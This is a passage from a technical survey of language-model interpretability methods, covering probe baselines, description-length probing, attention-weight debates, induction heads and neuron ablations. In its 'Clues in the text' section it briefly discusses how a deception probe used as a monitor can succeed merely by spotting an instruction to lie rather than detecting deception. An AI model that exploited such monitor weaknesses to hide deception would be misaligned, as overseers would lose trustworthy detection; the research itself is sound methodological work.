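| What the probe was given | Real tags | Selectivity | Control tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 20.6 | 75.7% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 | 71.2% |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 | 65.2% |

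The probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than the probe on a random network, but the word's identity is much harder to read from layer 2. The layer 2 probe therefore had less opportunity to memorise and must have relied more on information the model had computed about the word's role.

The last column also shows a weakness in the reasoning behind control tasks. Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn the random labels. If that were strictly true, control accuracy would be the same for every layer, and it isn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a stronger case of this problem when it replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the model. Prompting learned little by itself in the paper's other tests, yet it got 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the paper. The paper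 concluded that random labels don't guarantee that a control score measures the probe alone. A random label is still a function of the word, which the hidden states encode.

Researchers still use control tasks widely. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original procedure for part-of-speech tags, and Barez and colleagues include control tasks and selectivity in their survey of mechanistic interpretability.

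### Why a hidden state can't add information

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues against restricting the probe at all. If the aim is to estimate how much information a hidden state carries about a property, a better probe always gives a better estimate, because any probe's log loss gives only a lower bound on that information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property.

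They then showed that the amount of information, taken literally, can't tell us anything about the model. Let $s$ be a sentence, $z$ a property of it such as the number of the subject, and $h = f(s)$ the sequence of hidden states that the model computes from it. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that no computation on $s$ can add information about $z$:

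$$I(z; s) \geq I(z; f(s)).$$

Now suppose that no two sentences ever produce the same hidden states. Then $f$ has an inverse, and recovering the sentence from the hidden states is itself a computation, to which the same inequality applies:

$$I(z; h) \geq I(z; f^{-1}(h)) = I(z; s).$$

Neither quantity is smaller than the other, so the hidden states carry exactly as much information about the property as the input sentence does. In the same sense, an encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, though nobody without the key can read it.

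The assumption that hidden states never coincide is mild. There are infinitely more vectors of real numbers than there are sentences, so an exact collision is extremely unlikely. Pimentel and colleagues set aside the fact that real computers round their numbers, but even with rounding, a hidden state of about a thousand numbers has more than enough possible values to keep sentences distinct.

By the same argument, a perfect probe would score the same on layer 1, layer 24 and an untrained network, because its score would depend only on how well an English sentence determines the property. Any difference researchers find between layers must therefore come from how hard the information is to extract.

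Their own experiments illustrate this, perhaps more vividly than they intended. They trained probes of up to several layers on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, picking the best of 50 for each estimate, and compared the results with those from fastText, a set of static word embeddings. The information BERT adds beyond the word itself is the gain:

$$G = H(z \mid \text{word}) - H(z \mid h).$$

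For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 3.61 bits with no input, an estimated 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's hidden state. BERT's gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish its gain was −0.13 bits. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because BERT's hidden state determines the word and so contains at least as much information as the word alone. The probe had a limited training set and failed to extract all of that information. BERT did better on the grammatical relations between words, but its largest gain over fastText, in English, was only about 12%.

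Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. Giving every word a single label removes ambiguity from the language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it is always one or the other. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memory is part of knowing a language. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs baselines. They thought the field should rigorously define ease of extraction and pursue it, but didn't attempt a definition themselves.

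It is hard to find fault with the proof, but it shows less than it might seem to about the value of simple probes. A model can't apply an arbitrary decoder to its own hidden states. At the end of a transformer, leaving aside normalisation, the preference for "are" over "is" is

$$z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}} = (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot h_L,$$

where $u_{\text{are}}$ and $u_{\text{is}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for those two words and $h_L$ is the final hidden state. If the number of the subject is to affect this choice, it has to make a difference along that one direction. Information that only a huge probe could recover is useless there. In earlier layers the case for linear probes is weaker, because later layers can still transform the information.

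### Measuring effort with description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a way to measure how much effort extraction takes, a month before Pimentel and colleagues published their argument. In its example, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The easier the labels are to predict from the hidden states, the shorter her message can be. The length of the shortest message is the minimum description length.

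Alice can shorten the message with a probe, but Bob needs the same probe to decode it. In the *online code*, she never sends the probe. She sends a first block of labels without any compression, and then both of them train identical probes on that block. Alice uses her probe to compress the next block, after which they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the position of the last label in block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the total length over $S$ blocks is

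$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_j \mid h_j).$$

Encoding each label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the current probe gave that label. A label predicted with probability close to 1 takes almost no bits, and one of two equally likely labels takes 1 bit.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 sentence fragments labelled singular or plural. She sends them in four blocks, once using a trained model's hidden states and once using an untrained model's.

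| Labels sent | Examples the probe has seen | Trained: bits per label | Trained: total | Untrained: bits per label | Untrained: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–500 | 200 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.6 | 180 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |
| All | | | **240** | | **420** |

Without a probe, the message would take 1,000 bits. After 500 examples the two probes perform identically, so their final scores would not distinguish the models. The online code is 180 bits longer for the untrained model because its probe needed more examples to reach that performance. Researchers don't need to choose one amount of training data, since the online code adds up the results from small amounts to large ones. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total each time.

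They applied the method to ELMo, using the data from Hewitt and Liang's experiments and one of their least selective probes, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
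| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on this layer, and code length ranked the two tasks correctly for all of them, while accuracy got the order wrong for eight.

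Code length also separates trained from untrained networks. For grammatical relations, a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors reached 90.3% accuracy, close to the trained model's 94.0%, but its code length was 106, compared with 74 for the trained model. The code length for the word vectors alone was 175, so context helps even in a random network, though less than in the trained one.

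Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, and both count towards the code length. Training therefore favours small probes. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the probe for real tags on layer 1 shrank to 55 and 35 units, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes agreed closely. Zhang and Bowman had exposed the difference between trained and untrained networks by limiting the probe's data, and Hewitt and Liang had raised selectivity by limiting its size, so both had in effect limited the probe's effort.

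Code length is probably the best general measure for probing, and it gives much steadier rankings than accuracy does. In one pair of runs, changing only the probe's random seed reversed which of ELMo's two layers had the higher accuracy. But a code length is only informative when compared with another obtained using the same labels, blocks and type of probe. Even a very short code doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

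### Properties that a model doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy used control datasets to test whether a trained model encodes mostly what its task requires. Unlike a control task, which changes the labels that the probe has to predict, a control dataset changes the model's training data so that a chosen property can't help with the task. For instance, if every sentence in the training data has a singular subject, knowing the subject's number never helps the model choose an answer. If a probe can still read number from the hidden states after training, its success can't be evidence that the model needed number for the task.

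The models encoded properties that were useless to them. Méloux and colleagues note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that one source of these properties is the word vectors a model starts with, which already carry a good deal of grammatical information and pass it on to the later layers.

This result undermines common uses of probing more than a negative selectivity score does. A researcher can deal with memorisation by using a smaller probe, more careful baselines or description length. None of these would help here, because the information is in the hidden states and may be very easy to extract. Its presence still does not show that the model uses it.

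### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had not corrected for the very large number of statistical tests that a scan involves, some of which will come out positive by chance.

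Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, and not only with probes. They cite reports that several other methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction, produce plausible explanations of random networks. In their own demonstration, they ran a BERT with entirely random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Many values in its hidden states correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted this with better than chance accuracy. The standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. It is harder to deal with effects that are well above chance but no larger than a random network produces.

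For these, they propose a formal version of the untrained baseline. The researcher computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the real model, such as the accuracy of a probe, and then repeats the entire analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T_b$ is the score for randomised network $b$. If 3 out of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, then $\hat{p} = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, provided that none of them does as well as the real model. For large models, which would be costly to randomise completely, they suggest cheaper alternatives such as resetting only some of the layers or shuffling the labels.

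They tried the test on three probing tasks with 100 randomised networks each:

- For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT passed.
- For geography, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the random ones and were clearly better by the end.

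In the geography result, much of the map of the world is already in the word vectors, and the layers above add a real but modest amount. Claims that a language model builds such a map in its deeper layers are therefore overstated.

Méloux and colleagues warn that BERT's other layers still contain information about parts of speech, even though they fail the test. Much of that information was already in the word vectors, and random layers preserve it, so the trained model can improve only slightly on the random one. The test measures what training adds to a chosen baseline, and a model may still depend heavily on information that a random network would also preserve. The sentiment experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so it is also weak evidence that BERT's layers add nothing.

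The choice of baseline also matters. In the geography experiment, the random networks kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison tested what the layers above them contribute. Randomising everything would have tested what the whole model contributes, which is a much easier test to pass. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report which baseline they used, how uncertain their result is, and whether they are claiming that the model encodes a property or computes with it.

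### Clues in the text

A probe on a trained model can also outperform probes on every random network without detecting the property it was meant to detect. A deception probe that only recognises the instruction to lie would do so, because a trained model represents the meaning of an instruction far better than a random one does. In a 2025 study of ways to reduce such leakage from the text, Boxo and colleagues reported that linear probes rely on textual evidence.

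A more direct check for this problem is to remove the revealing passages and see whether the probe still works, or to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. Random networks and random labels don't catch the problem, because both remove the signal along with the clue. If the text classifier does equally well, the hidden states have added nothing that a reader couldn't find in the conversation. That may be acceptable for a monitor that uses little compute, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect what the text doesn't reveal.

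Researchers can sometimes design a control around the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. For the control, the researchers therefore shuffled the success labels only among states at the same position. Position was then equally informative in the real task and the control, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

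This follows the logic of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, with a better choice of what to hold fixed. Randomising labels by word was sensible for parts of speech, where the word is the obvious shortcut, but it would have been useless here.

The BlackboxNLP workshop made such checks the subject of a reproducibility challenge in 2026, with submissions due at the end of July. The organisers cited the dead-salmon results and the concern about textual leakage. They invited participants to test published interpretability findings by strengthening the baselines, including random and trivial ones, by trying other models, languages and datasets, or by removing parts of a method to see which ones produce the reported gains. They welcomed negative results, which they said often lack a suitable venue because the work is so narrow in scope.

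## Attention patterns as evidence

A probe needs labelled examples and training, and either can inflate its score. Obtaining attention weights requires neither, because a transformer computes them every time it processes text. Each head exponentiates its scaled query-key scores $s_{t,t'}$ and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving $A_{t,t'} = e^{s_{t,t'}} / \sum_j e^{s_{t,j}}$.

Suppose a head at "cabinet" computes the scores 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 for the five words of "The keys to the cabinet". The exponentials are 1, 20.1, 1, 1 and 2.7, which add up to 25.8. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a weight of 0.78 on "keys", 0.11 on "cabinet" and 0.04 on each of the other three words.

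The weight of 0.78 can look like a measure of how important "keys" is. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called attention naturally interpretable because a weight has a clear meaning: how much one word counts in computing the next hidden state of another. But BERT-base has 144 heads, and each computes $128 \times 128$ weights on a text of 128 tokens, or about 2.4 million in total. Anyone who looks through that many weights will find some that resemble grammar, so researchers needed a way to score them.

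### Heads that match syntactic relations

Clark and colleagues treated each head of BERT-base as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word it weights most. They compared these predictions with annotated dependency trees for *Wall Street Journal* articles. Since many relations have a typical position (the verb is often two words to the left of its object, as in "read the book"), they also scored a baseline that always picks the word at the best fixed position for each relation.

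| Relation | Best head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Possessive and noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Particle and verb ("give up") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The particle head is the most accurate, but its baseline, a fixed rule, does nearly as well. The direct-object head is more than twice as accurate as its baseline. No single head captures syntax in general. The best head for subjects, the relation that matters for agreement, is only 13 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the next word.

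Clark and colleagues measured what BERT's 144 attention heads encode together by training a probe on the attention weights of all of them. The probe identified the correct parent in the dependency tree for 61% of words, and for 77% when it was also given static word vectors. The second version reached only 30% with a BERT whose weights were random above the word vectors, so training accounts for most of the result. However, a simple network given only the word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%.

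Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of each stretch of text. The separator occurred twice in their segments of about 128 tokens, so equal weights would have given it about 1/64 of the attention. They suggested that a head attends to the separator as a way of doing nothing when its function doesn't apply. The direct-object head, for example, gave it most of the weight when the current word was not a noun. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in the weights on the separator had almost no effect on BERT's predictions, so some of the largest weights in the model were on a token that seemed to contribute very little.

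### Pruning a translation model

An attention head can match a syntactic relation without mattering to the model's output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) tested which heads matter by removing them from transformers that translate English into Russian. It also examined heads in German and French systems. It focused on the encoder, which reads the English sentence and has six layers of eight heads each.

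Some attention heads gave their largest weight to an adjacent word at least 90% of the time, and others followed syntactic relations. On one dataset, the best head for linking a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, while always choosing the word at a fixed position was right 41% of the time. In every model studied, one head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

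For the pruning, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and trained the model further on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big).$$

The gates are random during training, and the sum is the expected number of heads still switched on. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping each head, so raising it removes more heads. By the end of training, nearly every gate was either fully open or fully closed.

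Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.15 points from about 30. On film subtitles, a model with only four encoder heads scored within 0.25 points of the full model. The heads with recognisable roles were removed last. When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, they still performed every role the researchers had identified.

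This is stronger evidence than a match with a dependency tree, since it comes from changing the model. But the encoder kept training as heads were removed, and some positional heads began to track syntax as well. The experiment therefore shows which heads a model can do without after adapting, though it may have used some of them before. The spare heads may also help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads throughout the English-Russian model, leaving 26 of 144, it scored 28.90, while a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41.

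Theoretical work has since tried to explain why models have both specialised and redundant heads. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a layer's capacity among several heads reduces interference between the relations it represents, until the heads become too small. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), data with $F$ hidden features require roughly one head per feature, so about $H - F$ of $H$ heads can be removed without much loss.

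### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers also used attention to explain individual predictions, usually by colouring the words of a text according to their weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such heat maps show why a model made its prediction. They worked mainly with an older design, in which a bidirectional LSTM reads the text and a single attention layer averages its hidden states. For a yes-or-no question, the prediction is

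$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the weight on position $t$, $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability.

If attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients (how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly) and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation with gradients, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts on hockey and baseball. It rose to about 0.65 on both datasets when they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately.

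If attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should also change it. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. The probability was still 0.01 when the weight was on "was" instead, and random shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006. Moving the weights did change the prediction in some cases, notably for patients whom the model identified as diabetic, where a few words were decisive.

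This can happen because the LSTM can carry the negative sentiment to every position. The sum inside the formula equals $\sum_t \alpha_t (\theta \cdot h_t)$, so if $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about $-4.6$ at every position, any weights that add up to one give a sum of about $-4.6$ and a probability of about 0.01. The hidden state at "was" also contains information about "waste", so the weight on that position does not measure the importance of the word "was" alone.

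Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlations but not the test with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. For a film review of average length (179 tokens), they could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one number. No trained model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

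In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test should first check whether the task needs attention at all. When they forced all the weights to be equal, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. They dropped the news dataset and another of newsgroup posts because attention made little difference there. To measure how much the weights vary by chance, they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. The weights already varied widely on patients without diabetes, which makes finding an alternative set of weights much less surprising.

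Above all, they required the alternative weights to come from a trained model that works on the entire dataset. They trained such an adversary, $a$, against the original model, $b$, by minimising

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b).$$

The first term measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and the second rewards the adversary for attention weights unlike the original's. On all four remaining datasets, they found adversaries that classified about as well as the original with substantially different attention weights. On most of these datasets, though, changing the weights reduced accuracy more than would be expected from Jain and Wallace's method.

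Finally, they tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights supplied from outside the network.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
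| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse, except on the anaemia data. Trained attention weights therefore contain information about which words are relevant to the task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that very different weights can support the same predictions, and they warned against treating attention as the only correct explanation of a prediction. A heat map can suggest which words to examine, but it doesn't establish that those words caused the prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned using attention to measure the importance of input words when saliency methods, such as gradients, exist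 for that purpose. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), still described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon".

Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned, rather than to explain its predictions. A head that tracks direct objects is informative about that even if some later task doesn't use it. This is a reasonable defence of their syntactic results, but it doesn't remove the problem with hidden states. That problem may be worse in a deep transformer than in a single LSTM, because every layer mixes information from different tokens again.

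### Weighting attention by what it moves

An attention weight is also only half of what a head does. The head multiplies each weight by a vector, and the vectors can differ in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product. Leaving out bias terms, the contribution of token $t'$ to the update at token $t$ is $A_{t,t'} W_O v_{t'}$, and its length is

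$$\| A_{t,t'}\, W_O v_{t'} \| = A_{t,t'}\, \| W_O v_{t'} \|.$$

Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.8 and "keys" a weight of 0.2, but their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 2. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "keys" one of length 0.4, five times as long.

Kobayashi and colleagues reanalysed the texts that Clark and colleagues had used and found that the separator generally contributed little in BERT despite its large attention weights. The larger its weight, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This strongly supports the idea that heads attend to the separator in order to do nothing. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's attention weight was almost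 unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

They also tested the measure on a German-English translation model, using attention to match German words to their English counterparts. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with raw weights and 25.0% with the lengths of the weighted vectors. Two widely used alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Earlier researchers had concluded that attention in such models gives noisy alignments, but part of the noise evidently came from how they measured attention.

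Measuring length still leaves out direction. Two long contributions can cancel out, and in the last layer a long vector may have no component along $u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}$, the direction that determines whether "are" or "is" gets the higher score.

### Induction heads

All of this work described heads one at a time. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took apart small transformers that had only one or two attention layers and no feed-forward modules. In the two-layer models they found pairs of heads that together carry out a simple algorithm. If a token A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A now appears again, the pair raises the probability of B:

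$$A\; B\; \dots\; A \;\rightarrow\; B.$$

Take a story in which "Mrs" is followed by "D", the first token of "Dursley", and "Mrs" then comes up again. The algorithm has three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at "D" puts its weight on the token before it. It adds to the hidden state at "D" the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. In a later layer, a second head at the new "Mrs" computes a query that matches tokens whose previous token was "Mrs". Its weight therefore falls on "D".
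3. The second head copies "D" into its output, which raises the logit of "D" as the next token.

The head in the later layer is the induction head. Its attention pattern is hard to explain by itself, since the word "D" doesn't resemble "Mrs". The two match only because of what the earlier head has written at the position of "D". This is why a standard one-layer transformer can't have induction heads.

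Researchers already knew of heads like the earlier one. Clark and colleagues had found four heads in BERT that put over half their attention on the previous token, and Voita and colleagues had found similar heads in translation models. The new contributions were an explanation of how one head uses another's output and an algorithm that works for any A and B. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this as a move from characterising individual heads to interpreting how pairs of them interact.

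Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in larger models. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where grammar and meaning can't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. The second requirement concerns the effect of the vector that the head moves, which attention weights don't show.

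Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. In-context learning often means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, but they used the term more broadly, for how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, at which the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

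The change was also visible in individual predictions. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

The timing alone is weak evidence for a cause. As Olsson and colleagues point out, models may be learning at this moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They therefore changed the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key:

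$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(a)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(a)\big)\, k_{j-1},$$

where $a$ is a number that each head learns. This does the earlier head's job, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

The most direct test was to remove induction heads (ablation). In small models without feed-forward modules, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with feed-forward modules, it clearly showed that induction heads contribute, but it was harder to show that they account for most of the effect. The researchers did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, so they described the claim that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models as a hypothesis supported mainly by correlations. The claim also concerned the broad measure of in-context learning rather than learning a task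 from examples.

Later work gives reasons to treat induction heads as one part of a larger mechanism. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that a complete account of how a model continues "ABABA" would also have to explain how it recognises the repeating pair and how attending to the right token leads it to predict that token. In 2025 Nam and colleagues trained gates to measure whether heads help or hinder a behaviour. According to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, their results reinforce the view that a head's effect can depend on context and on other heads. If so, a head's average effect across many texts may hide different roles in individual texts.

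### Testing a pattern with an intervention

Suppose a head at "cabinet" puts most of its weight on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet". The weight alone shows only where the head's update could have come from. Checking the lengths of the vectors would show whether "keys" contributed most of it. Neither result shows that the update contains the subject's number, since the head might instead move the meaning of "keys" or its position in the sentence.

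Removing the head and recomputing $z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}$ tests whether the head matters for the verb. If the preference for "are" shrinks, the head contributes to it, though perhaps through something other than number. Replacing the head's output with its output on "The key to the cabinet", a form of activation patching, isolates the effect of number more precisely. If neither intervention changes the difference, the head may be irrelevant, or other heads may supply the same information. The attention pattern is most useful for choosing which of a model's hundreds or thousands of heads to test.

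## Removing or altering neurons and directions

Removing an attention head deletes everything it adds to the hidden state. To study one property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, researchers often make a smaller change. They set a single neuron to zero, or alter the hidden state along one direction, such as the one a linear probe learns, and see what happens to the output.

### The sentiment neuron

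Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly one character) of text. They then trained a linear probe on the network's 4,096 units to separate positive reviews from negative ones, and found that one unit accounted for most of the probe's performance. On film reviews from the website IMDB, a threshold on this unit alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

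They also found that changing the unit's value while the network was writing influenced the output. When they held it at 1, the network produced reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and when they held it at −1, it produced complaints about broken products, though sometimes with a positive sentence mixed in.

Radford and colleagues also inferred from the two accuracies that this one unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by deleting the unit from the probe's input and retraining the probe.

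| Units available to the probe | Single sentences from film reviews | Full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |

The probe was almost as accurate without the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them were more accurate than the sentiment neuron on the single sentences. The rest of the network therefore held much the same information, so the inference from the two accuracies was wrong. But this experiment removed the unit only from the probe's input, not from the language model, so it doesn't show how the model would generate text without it.

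They also found a weakness in the network's final state, which all these probes use as input. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of each single-sentence input cut the full probe's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. The state evidently depends heavily on the last few words, so a probe that seems to measure the sentiment of a whole review may be measuring the sentiment of its ending.

### Two units for singular and plural

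Linzen and colleagues had observed single units that tracked whether a subject was singular or plural, but had not altered them. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed units from the language model of Gulordava and colleagues, which has two layers of 650 units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and counted how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Their test sentences came from templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

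Units 776 and 988 in the second layer stood out. The table gives results for sentences like "the boy near the car greets the guy". A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Subject | Noun before the verb | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| Singular | Plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
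| Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Without unit 776, the model does no better than guessing on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and removing unit 988 has the same effect on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. No other unit's removal consistently had such an effect.

To explain how the two units work, Lakretz and colleagues looked at the LSTM's update rule. Each unit has a memory cell $C$, which changes at every word:

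$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t.$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{C}_t$ is the candidate value. Suppose that at "boy" the singular unit has $f = 0$ and $i = 1$, so it discards its old value and stores a new one, say −1. At "near", "the" and "cars", it has $f = 1$ and $i = 0$. Each update then gives $1 \times (-1) + 0 \times \tilde{C}_t = -1$, so the value is still −1 at the verb. For a plural subject, the input gate stays closed and the unit stores nothing, which is why setting the unit to zero harms only sentences with singular subjects. The plural unit works the same way, with singular and plural swapped. The measured gates came close to this pattern.

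The gates need a signal for when the subject ends and when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from all the units, how many phrases are still open at each word. Among the units with the largest weights was unit 1150, whose activity rises between subject and verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when another clause separates them. It has unusually strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes both units to keep what they have stored.

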